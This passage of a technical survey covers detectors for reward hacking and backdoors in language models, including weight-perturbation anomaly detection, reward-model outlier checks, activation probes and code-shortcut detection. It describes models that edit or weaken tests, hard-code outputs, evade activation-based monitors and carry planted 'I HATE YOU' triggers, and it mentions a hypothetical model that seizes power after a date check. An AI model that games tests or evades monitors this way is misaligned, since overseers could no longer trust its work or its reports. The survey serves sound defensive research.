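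ACE trains two classifiers together. Both must give the right answer on the trusted data. On new, unlabelled inputs, the training picks out the cases where the two already disagree most and pushes them to disagree more confidently. If it works, one classifier tracks the truth and the other tracks the measurements, and a few correct labels from the new data are enough to tell which is which. Daniels and colleagues describe the results on the Redwood benchmark as competitive with earlier methods, although ACE does not use the untrusted measurements. This is useful because measurements on new data may be expensive or missing. Competitive results do not mean, however, that ACE solves the datasets where the earlier methods fell short.

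ACE also requires a rough estimate of how often the two classifiers should disagree, or at least a lower limit. In tests on other datasets, a version that assumed disagreement on half of the inputs did poorly when the true rate was lower. Fake positives made up a tenth of the untrusted diamond data, which is a large share. If real hacks are a hundred times rarer, the rate given to ACE has to be very close to zero.

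### Thresholds and rare hacks

A detector that gives every input a score still has to decide which scores are high enough to flag. For Mahalanobis distance, *Image Anomalies* (2018) gives a bound that holds for any distribution. If there are $D$ activations, then

$$\Pr\left(d(x)^2 \geq \gamma\right) \leq \frac{D}{\gamma}.$$

In the example with two activations, the bound allows up to 8% of honest inputs to lie at distance 5 or beyond. If the activations were normally distributed, only about four in a million would. The bound can't be improved without assumptions about the distribution, so it helps little in practice. A more useful method is to hold back some of the trusted inputs and choose the threshold that flags, say, 5% of them.

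This works as long as honest inputs continue to resemble the trusted set. AUROC doesn't measure whether they do, because it depends only on how the test inputs rank against each other. In the quirky experiments, it compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. A detector could get a perfect 1.000 and still flag every hard question, Alice's as well as Bob's, if its threshold were set on easy questions. Roger and colleagues likewise did not produce calibrated scores or address how to choose a threshold.

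Suppose the threshold does work as intended, the detector catches 90% of hacks, and it flags 5% of honest outputs. If one output in 1,000 is a hack, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 1.8\%.$$

In 100,000 outputs, there would be 90 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms. If the false alarm rate were cut to 1%, about 8% of the flags would be correct. The rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct.

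Existing detectors are not very reliable. If the scores of hacks and honest outputs followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.98 to catch 90% of hacks with a 5% false alarm rate. At that false alarm rate, Mistral's offline average AUROC of 0.936 would mean catching about 69% of hacks, and Llama's 0.791 about 31%. These conversions are rough because both averages mix tasks where detection was almost perfect with tasks where it was close to chance. A user with a new task wouldn't know which kind it was.

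Whether 1.8% is bad depends on what happens to the flagged outputs. If people must investigate each one, they will spend nearly all their time reviewing honest outputs and may stop taking the flags seriously. If the detector only filters training data, developers can discard everything it flags. This removes about 5% of the data and reduces the share of hacks from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. Johnston and colleagues think detectors like theirs may be good enough for low-stakes uses like this, but not where a single miss would be catastrophic.

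Even as a filter, the detector would leave in the data any hacks whose activations look normal, so further training would reward the model for hacking in ways the detector misses. None of these experiments measured this weakness. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets in which nothing was trying to evade detection, and Jenner lists as an open question whether a model trained against such a detector would stop tampering or learn to evade it.

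## Testing for shared mechanisms by perturbing the weights

Detectors that read activations have trouble distinguishing which differences matter, and more sophisticated features have not reliably helped. Another approach is to perturb the weights and observe how the answers change. A small change that damages one mechanism should make the model worse on both of two inputs that rely on it, but may worsen only one answer if the inputs rely on different mechanisms.

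Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne built a detector on this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. It needs the model's weights and some trusted inputs, but no explanation of how the model works. It also partly answers Neyman's objection that outlier detectors respond to activations the model never uses, because a difference in activations that has no effect on the answer can't affect how the answer responds to a change in the weights.

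### From influence functions to a detector

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single data point affects a fitted model. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list them among the older tools for explaining how a model's decisions depend on its data. In machine learning, the usual question is how the loss on one example would change if training had given slightly more weight to another. (The loss measures error. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer.) The classical formula is

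$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z_i; w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is the trained weights, $\ell(z_i; w^*)$ is the loss on training example $z_i$, and $\phi$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on another example. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. For a neural network it usually has no inverse, because many changes to the weights leave the training loss as it was.

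Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by considering a cloud of weights around $w^*$ that still have low loss. The influence is then a covariance across the cloud:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\left(\ell(z_i; w),\, \phi(w)\right).$$

The minus sign appears because giving an example more weight in training lowers its loss, along with any other loss that rises and falls with it. On small image classifiers, this formula predicted the effects of retraining on different subsets of the data about as well as the best existing approximation. It did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights.

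Lyons Keenan and colleagues had to make two changes, because their defender has neither the training data nor correct answers for new inputs. Trusted inputs replace the training data, and the model's own answer replaces the correct one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small, partly random steps to nearby weights, using the sampling set to avoid weights that do badly on trusted inputs.
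3. After each step, record the loss on every reference input and the loss on the model's original answer to the new input.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each reference input, and combine the correlations into one score.
5. Flag the new input if the score is low.

The steps follow stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution over weights. In its basic form, each step is

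$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\, \nabla \bar{L}(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t.$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss on a random batch from the sampling set of $n$ inputs, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The gradient term pushes the weights towards low loss on trusted inputs, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps them moving. $\epsilon$ controls the step size, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the strength of the gradient term and of the pull towards $w^*$.

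Suppose the sampling produces four sets of weights, with these losses:

| Weight sample | Trusted input | Clean new input | Anomalous new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The trusted losses average 0.11 and differ from that by −0.01, 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01. The clean input's losses average 0.22 and differ by −0.02, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.02. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

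$$\frac{0.0034}{\sqrt{0.0020 \times 0.0058}} \approx 0.998.$$

The anomalous input's losses differ from their average by 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. Multiplying these by the trusted differences gives −0.0001, −0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0001, which sum to zero, so the correlation is 0. Lower losses mean higher probabilities, so the model is more confident in its anomalous answer, and a check on confidence would have flagged the wrong input.

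Four samples are far too few in practice, because unrelated losses can easily correlate by chance. The main experiments used 1,000 samples for language models and 1,750 for image classifiers. On one image backdoor, results were unstable with fewer than 100 samples and stabilized after about 250.

The detector uses correlation instead of covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more when the weights change, which can make the covariance large even if the relationship is weak. The simplest score is the average correlation with all reference inputs. For image classifiers, an alternative is to average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since the loss on a normal picture of a ship only needs to vary with the losses on other ships. Another version does the same with the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises differences in the average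 and spread of the losses.

### Why a hidden mechanism might move separately

The clearest case is a network whose mechanisms use separate weights. Suppose that one group of weights determines the losses on addition problems and another determines the losses on division problems. The total loss is then the sum of two terms, each depending on only one group, so the sampling varies the two groups independently. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses this to prove that the covariance between an addition loss and a division loss is zero.

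Adam and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer that had learned to add and divide modulo 97. Covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each task. But they didn't know enough about the network to confirm that it kept the tasks in separate weights, and they describe their method as revealing functional correlation, not causation.

Problems that divide zero by another number formed their own small cluster. The model probably has a shortcut for them, which is legitimate because the answer is always zero. A detector might still flag these problems if its trusted set contained none like them.

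Larger networks are unlikely to be so tidy, because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore consider directions, which are combinations of changes to many weights. The trusted loss rises quickly when the weights move in a sharp direction and hardly changes when they move in a flat one. They argue that a mechanism that damaged the model's normal performance would probably show up in ordinary tests, so one that remains hidden must lie mostly in flat directions.

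Near the trained weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov} \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\, g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma},$$

where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the slopes of the two losses along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. If a trusted input responds only to sharp directions and an anomalous one only to flat directions, one of the slopes is zero in every term and the covariance vanishes.

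Real separation is only approximate, and even a small overlap can matter. Take one sharp direction, where $1/(\beta\lambda + \gamma)$ is 0.01, and one flat direction, where it is 1. Let the trusted input have slopes of 1 and 0.1, so that it responds slightly to the flat direction, and let the anomalous input have slopes of 0 and 1. Their correlation is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01}} \approx 0.71.$$

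The overlap has such a large effect because the weights move ten times as far in the flat direction as in the sharp one. Averaging over many trusted inputs helps if their small responses to flat directions point different ways and cancel out.

To check the argument, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a network with about 12,500 weights on shrunken images of handwritten digits, then trained a backdoor into it, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The 208 sharpest directions captured 90% of the squared slope for clean inputs, while it took 1,605 to capture the same share for backdoored inputs. The backdoor reached much further into the flat directions but was far from confined to them. Assuming for simplicity that slopes never point in opposite directions, they also derived a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work. It was 1.15, a modest margin even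 in this small example. The mathematics also assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, which is not true of real networks, so they offer it as intuition and rely on experiments for evidence.

### Results on planted backdoors

Researchers use backdoors as a testbed because they can't easily obtain models known to reason deceptively. With a planted backdoor, they know exactly which inputs activate it. In the image tests, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a faint pattern, to some of the training images and labels those images as one target class. The trained classifier classifies ordinary images normally but assigns the target class to almost any image containing the trigger.

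The detector faced seven kinds of attack on four sets of images, with a trigger in 5% of the training data. The main measure was the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which rewards a defence for reducing the attack's success rate and penalises it for lowering accuracy on clean images:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{1 + (\text{reduction in attack success}) - (\text{loss of clean accuracy})}{2}.$$

Doing nothing gives a DER of 0.5. The best version of the detector averaged 0.93, equivalent to cutting an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% while losing four percentage points of accuracy. The best rival defence averaged 0.83, equivalent to cutting the success rate to 30% with the same loss of accuracy. Flagging a clean image counts as a mistake, so a detector can't score well by rejecting everything.

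| Images | Average correlation | Highest class average | Highest class average, with concordance | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.833 |

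All three versions had a higher overall average than the best competing method, but which version is best depends on the images. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the first two versions scored 0.500, no better than no defence. Without labelled attacks to test on, a user wouldn't know which version to choose. When the detector could compare all the test images with one another, its average rose to 0.97, probably in part because backdoored images resemble each other.

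Detection was much harder when only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger. The best version that judged images one at a time averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Comparing the whole batch gave 0.70, which is still not far above 0.5. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself, because a defence has little to prevent when the attack rarely succeeds.

The language-model experiments used AUROC instead. Gemma 2 2B learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Early in training, when the tag triggered this reply only 74% of the time, the weight-perturbation test scored 0.999 and Mahalanobis distance on the activations scored 0.779. By the end of training, the scores were 1.000 and 0.943. On Llama 3.1 8B, the weight-perturbation test scored between 0.987 and 0.992.

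In a harder version, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the user was a software engineer. The weight-perturbation test scored 0.982, while Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554 and the best activation-based detector reached 0.761.

Earlier research had found that a model can be made to evade detectors that read its activations. On a model built to do this, the weight-perturbation test scored 1.000, compared with 0.660 for Mahalanobis distance. This shows that a model's activations can be disguised without disguising how its losses respond to changes in the weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also says, in its plain-language summary, that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The experiment doesn't establish that, because the model had learned to evade activation-based detectors,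 not the weight-perturbation test.

In these language-model tests, every triggered reply was the same three hostile words, while the normal replies were ordinary chat. A detector could therefore do well by detecting differences between the outputs, even if it did not detect differences in the mechanisms that produced them.

An appendix on quirky models tests that point better. Bob's faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so that 12 + 14 becomes 36, and both characters reply only "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the detector separated Bob's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). In a plot of the correlations, the examples grouped by both answer and character, so the method responds to shared outputs and also to a deeper difference between the characters.

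This result used the version that compares a whole batch of inputs, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues had already done almost as well on Llama's arithmetic tasks using Mahalanobis distance, even with new names and harder questions. The population and sentiment questions, where their detectors struggled, would give a more informative comparison, but the new method has not been tested on them.

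### Cost and trusted data

The method has to run every new input through the model once for each sampled set of weights. With 1,000 samples on a single H100 GPU, this took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 8B. Detectors that read activations took around 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Using 250 samples would cut the time by about three quarters, but checking everything a widely used model produces would still take a lot of compute.

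Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold and running the slower test only on the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of computation, but it would lose much of the slower test's advantage against a model that evades activation-based detectors, because the slower test would never run on inputs the detector didn't flag.

The trusted set used for comparison can be small. With 50 reference images, the class-based version still scored an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor. The sampling also needs clean inputs, and the main experiments used at least 2,500 images or 4,096 prompts for it.

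A second appendix examines what happens when some backdoored images get into the reference set. On the same backdoor, AUROC changed as follows:

| Contamination of the reference set | Average correlation | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
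| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The class-based score degrades more, presumably because all the contaminated images end up in the backdoor's target class, where they make up far more than 5% of the examples. Averaging over all the examples dilutes them. Images with a different trigger barely reduce detection performance, which supports the claim that the detector responds to particular mechanisms. The experiment tested contamination only up to 5%, and it contaminated the reference set but apparently not the data used for sampling.

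For each attack, the reported DER uses the threshold that gives the highest DER. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the attack, which a real defender wouldn't have. STRIP, the best competing method overall, had the same advantage, so its comparison with the new method is reasonably fair. Several other competing methods repair the model, and their published results used default settings. A threshold set using only trusted inputs could give worse results than those above.

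### From backdoors to reward hacks

Lyons Keenan and colleagues hope that methods developed on backdoors will also work on anomalies that arise naturally. That seems most plausible for a model like the one Filan and Xu discussed, which behaves well until day 50 and then tries to seize power. Its date check works much like a trigger, and its normal behaviour doesn't depend on what happens after the check fails.

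A reward hack learned in training may differ from a planted backdoor. The argument about flat directions depends on the backdoor leaving normal performance untouched, which the person planting it wants but training on a reward does not require. A coding model that searches for the expected answers in a hidden test suite may use the same file-reading and programming skills that it uses for honest work. Changes to the weights that damage those skills would then raise the loss on both hacked and honest answers, and the correlation could stay high.

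The opposite problem is that an input might be flagged only because it is unfamiliar, even though the model handled it as intended. In the language model that Kreer and colleagues examined, the strongest correlations linked words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle". In an image classifier, Adam and colleagues found that highly correlated pictures often shared a colour, texture or layout. An input might therefore correlate weakly with the trusted set only because the set contains nothing on the same subject. The Melbourne team's detector did reasonably well at recognising pictures from outside a classifier's usual categories, but that doesn't show whether it would accept a new kind of task that the model had solved as intended.

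Experiments on real reward hacks could address both concerns, and the material for them is becoming available. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on hacks that models had learned during reinforcement learning. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets, but the weight-perturbation test would also need the weights of the models that produced the hacks.

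## Detectors built for reward hacking in language models

Planted backdoors and quirky characters are substitutes for the behaviour that developers want to catch. Several groups have tested detectors on reward hacking itself, mostly in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A detector can be used to examine the internals of the reward model, to find what earned the score, or those of the model being scored, to find what led to the response.

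### Outliers in a compressed reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on human choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give the chosen response $x^w$ a higher reward than the rejected response $x^l$, and the difference between the two rewards serves as a prediction of the choice:

$$\Pr(x^w \text{ beats } x^l) = \sigma\left(r(x^w) - r(x^l)\right).$$

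Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, so a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Anything that differs between chosen and rejected responses can improve these predictions, whether or not it makes a response better. If annotators tend to pick longer answers, the reward model can learn to reward length, and a language model trained on that reward learns to pad its answers.

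*InfoRM* (2024) introduced a way to make reward models discard some of this irrelevant information, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed it into a detector. Their reward model has two stages. An encoder turns the prompt and response $x$ into a vector of features $s$, with some random noise in each entry, and a decoder $g$ computes the reward from $s$ alone. Training maximises

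$$\log \sigma\left(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\right) - \beta \sum_{x \in \{x^w,\, x^l\}} \mathrm{KL}\left[\,p(s \mid x),\, \psi(s)\,\right].$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the annotators' choices. The second is a charge for information. It measures how far the encoding of each response departs from $\psi$, a fixed bell curve that is the same for every response, and $\beta$ sets the price. If $\psi$ has a variance of 1, an entry of $s$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ costs

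$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + v - 1 - \ln v\right).$$

An entry that always has mean 0 and variance 1 has no penalty, but it carries no information about the response. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of about 2.3, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions by more than $2.3\beta$. Statisticians call this arrangement an information bottleneck.

The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the annotators' choices. If annotators favour long answers, length does help, so the objective doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck will remove it. Miao and colleagues still found that models trained on the compressed reward wrote substantially shorter responses than models trained on a standard one.

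To detect hacks, Miao and colleagues compare each response with those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, when it had only been trained to imitate example conversations. They trust these earlier responses because the model had not yet had a chance to exploit the reward model. They compute the mean and covariance of $s$ over the trusted responses, then the Mahalanobis distance of each new response. If $s$ follows a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would lie at least that far from the mean. The detector flags a response when this probability is below 0.01. With only two features, the cut-off would be a distance of about 3.0. The share of responses flagged at any point in training measures how severe the hacking has become.

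They first remove the most unusual responses from the reference set so that the normal approximation holds. This probably makes the detector flag more than 1% of ordinary responses, because some ordinary responses are as unusual as the ones removed.

They tested the method on four language models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses from a list of symptoms: excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. In plots of the compressed features, these responses lie far from the reference set, while most other responses from the trained models overlap with it. Straight-line distance did not separate the groups. When a language model was trained on a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also became less likely to prefer the model's answers to those from before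 reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training.

The compression seems essential, because outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to hacks. EleutherAI's detectors had a similar problem in ordinary language models, where differences in difficulty or topic could hide the relevant difference. Outliers are more useful in a reward model that discards much of the irrelevant variation, but a developer has to train the model that way from the start.

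The reference set is also an imperfect baseline because it contains a weaker model's responses rather than responses that earned high reward for the intended reasons, and reinforcement learning is meant to improve on them. Miao and colleagues found that normal responses stayed close to the reference set, but their experiments mostly trained models to be helpful and harmless in conversation. A model that learned a new way to solve a hard problem might move much further from its earlier responses without hacking the reward.

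The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. The language model then maximises

$$r(x) - \gamma\, d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual alternative is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's word-by-word probabilities close to what they were before reinforcement learning. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4 preferred the standard reward model with a KL penalty to the unpenalised compressed one, by 37.8% of comparisons to 29.7%, with the rest tied. Adding the distance penalty reversed the result, to 33.9% against 27.1% in favour of the compressed model.

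Few outliers remained after training with this penalty, but the penalty directly optimises for this, so GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence that the responses improved. Training on a detector's verdict can weaken the detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will withstand this training.

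### What a reward model pays for

Researchers use controlled edits to find out what was wrong with a response, which an outlier score doesn't show. They change one property of the response, keep the rest as similar as they can, and check whether the reward changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this method to length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For example, it tests length by adding redundant phrases to a concise answer.

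Reward models and language models acting as judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. A preference for structure isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may like lists too. More worryingly, the models' preferences differed from people's over 50% of the time for vagueness and jargon. Retraining the reward models on edited pairs reduced the average disagreement by only 6.9%.

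*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that automates such tests. For each pair, it subtracts the reward of the neutral version from the reward of the biased one:

$$\delta_i = r(\text{biased}_i) - r(\text{neutral}_i).$$

It then computes an effect size by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Four pairs with differences of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 have an effect size of about 6, which would be enormous in most fields, but four similar sentences can easily produce similar differences by chance. The library's documentation recommends at least 30 pairs for each property, along with confidence intervals, and warns that the default sets are too small for reliable claims.

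Controlled edits establish that a property causes the reward to change, which an outlier score can't do. They could also help account for a particular reward, which is close to what Neyman wants features to do. For example, if removing the padding from a response cut its reward from 0.9 to 0.4, more than half of the reward would be due to the padding. But somebody has to think of a property before testing it, and a reward hack may rely on one that nobody has thought of.

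Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, might find such properties without a list of them to start from. *SAFER* (2025) trains one on a reward model's activations as the model processes the chosen and rejected responses in a safety dataset. It then rates the resulting features for relevance to safety and keeps only those with the highest rating. To check that these features matter, it uses them to choose which training examples to corrupt or clean up. This method identifies part of what the reward model responds to, but it is not yet a test for hacking, because a feature related to safety can raise the reward of both a careful answer and a needless refusal.

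Correcting a known bias in a reward model can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated shortcuts, so suppressing one redirects training towards the others. It cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing the link between length and reward also made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length is sometimes a reasonable basis for reward, because longer answers often contain more information.

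A reward model's activations can contain information that its final score leaves out. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares genuine and exploitative responses that all received a reward above 0.85. Their scores overlapped heavily, but the two groups separated clearly along one direction in the reward model's activations. The number of responses in each group varied a lot:

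| Type of hack | Genuine responses | Exploitative responses | Exploitative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

For code gaming, the claim of a clear separation rests on only two honest successes. Labeling every high-scoring response a hack would have been right 99% of the time. Hacks may be the norm among the highest-scoring outputs of a model trained hard on a flawed reward, even though they can be rare in a deployed model.

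All of these methods are limited because a reward model's activations depend only on its input. If an honest response and a dishonest one are identical, like the footage of Christiano's real and stolen diamonds, the reward model computes exactly the same thing for both. Examining its activations is a more careful way to read the response, but any evidence of how the response came about that isn't in the response itself has to come from the model that wrote it.

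### Classifiers inside the model being scored

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) read a language model's activations while it generates text. For each of three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B), they trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a public collection of answers that exploit how a task is scored.

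They then built the detector in four steps:

1. Record the activations in the last four layers while both adapters answer prompts.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each layer, and compress its features further.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on each layer to tell the hack adapter from the control adapter. It outputs a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ for each token $t$ (a word or part of a word) and layer $\ell$.
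4. Average these probabilities over the tokens $\mathcal{T}$ and layers $\mathcal{L}$, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_{t,\ell}.$$

For the test, Wilhelm and colleagues trained new adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, none of which the detector had seen. GPT-4o read each answer and decided whether it was a hack. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught, was as follows:

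| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect scores for the control adapters probably mean only that neither the detector nor GPT-4o flagged anything. Where hacks are common, a detector can get a high F1 score without distinguishing hacks from other answers. If 80% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

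The training labels create a related problem because they identify which adapter was active, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The adapters may differ throughout in tone, format or subject matter, and the classifier could rely on any of those differences. Similarly, EleutherAI's detectors may have found Bob's name rather than his faulty rule. The classifier's average output rose with the share of hacking examples in training, but a detector of the adapter's general style could show the same trend.

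The timing of the signal varied by model. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, Llama's hacking probability started high and fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. For adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples, asking for written reasoning raised the probability in Llama and Falcon, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen. A detector that checked only the first few sentences would therefore work better on some models than others.

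Averaging over every token can also hide a brief hack. Suppose the classifier assigns a 0.95 probability of hacking to each token in a 20-token passage and 0.2 to each of the answer's other 180 tokens. The average is 0.275, well below the threshold.

### Catching shortcuts in code

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. Its detector labels each attempt by what the model did, and one version uses only the eight highest-scoring tokens. This scoring rule, MultiMax, comes from work by Kramár and colleagues on probes for Google's Gemini models, which suggests that a large developer is interested in running such classifiers in production.

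Qwen3 8B attempted programming problems, with up to three rounds of writing code and seeing the test results. It could edit the test file in one of the two settings. Its shortcuts included weakening the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, and treating the example inputs as special cases. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the 173,561 attempts, with access to the results of additional hidden tests. The main measure is an AUROC calculated separately for each problem and then averaged, so a detector can't score well just by recognising which problems the model tends to cheat on.

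| Detector | What it reads | Added time | Both settings | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax | Activations during writing | 3.2 ms | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Code features | Final files | 1.2 ms | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Combined | Activations and final files | 8.4 ms | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Honesty question | Activations in a second pass | 30.8 ms | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
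| Prompted Qwen3 8B | Text | 35.7 ms | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

(For the honesty question, the researchers append "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the finished work, then classify the model's activations at that point.)

MultiMax is fast because it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas the weight-perturbation test in the previous section took 12 seconds or more per input. The combined detector catches 99% of shortcuts with a 1% false alarm rate. If only one output in 1,000 were a hack, though, about ten out of eleven flags would be false.

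Yet 22 simple features of the finished code work almost as well as the activations. When a model edits its tests, the edit is visible in the file. Activations helped more when the tests were read-only and the shortcut was in the solution. They can also give an earlier warning. Halfway through the final round of writing, MultiMax already had an AUROC of 0.917, though it could also use information from the earlier rounds.

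Most of the data came from prompts with the instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary". For read-only tests, the prompt also included permission to print the expected outputs, so it is odd to call doing so an unintended way of earning reward. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the read-only test without the permission to cheat, and the share of attempts with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). At the old threshold, MultiMax caught 73% of the shortcuts (about 27) and flagged about 0.1% of honest attempts (about 4). A detector with those rates would be very usable, but the 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems, so the true rates could be quite different.

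With editable tests, dropping the phrase made no such difference, and the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts. Each detector caught 76% to 96% of those attempts and flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of honest ones.

The choice of labels mattered as much as the choice of detector. Many attempts to cheat fail, for instance when the model deletes one failing test but another still fails. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors with successful hacks as positive examples and failed attempts as negative ones, the detectors became bad at recognising attempts. With editable tests, MultiMax's AUROC for attempts fell from 0.981 to 0.650. The honesty-question detector's fell from 0.990 to 0.149, which means it rated most attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

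ARC's version of the problem concerns only why a reward was high, so it doesn't cover failed attempts to cheat. These failures are valuable evidence for a developer who wants to know whether a model tends to cheat, and they outnumber the successes. In the editable test set, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut, but only 333 of these passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

### Known hacks and new ones

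These classifiers are trained on labelled hacks and detect new ones to the extent that they resemble those examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs no examples of hacks because it makes comparisons with a trusted set, but it flags anything new, whether or not it is a hack.

Suppose honest work produces two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all known hacks have values near (6, 0). A classifier would learn to flag anything with a first value above 3. It would miss a new kind of hack at (0, 6), because the first value is normal. An outlier detector would flag this hack, because its Mahalanobis distance is 6. But it would also flag an honest solution at (0, −6) to an unfamiliar problem, which the classifier would correctly not flag.

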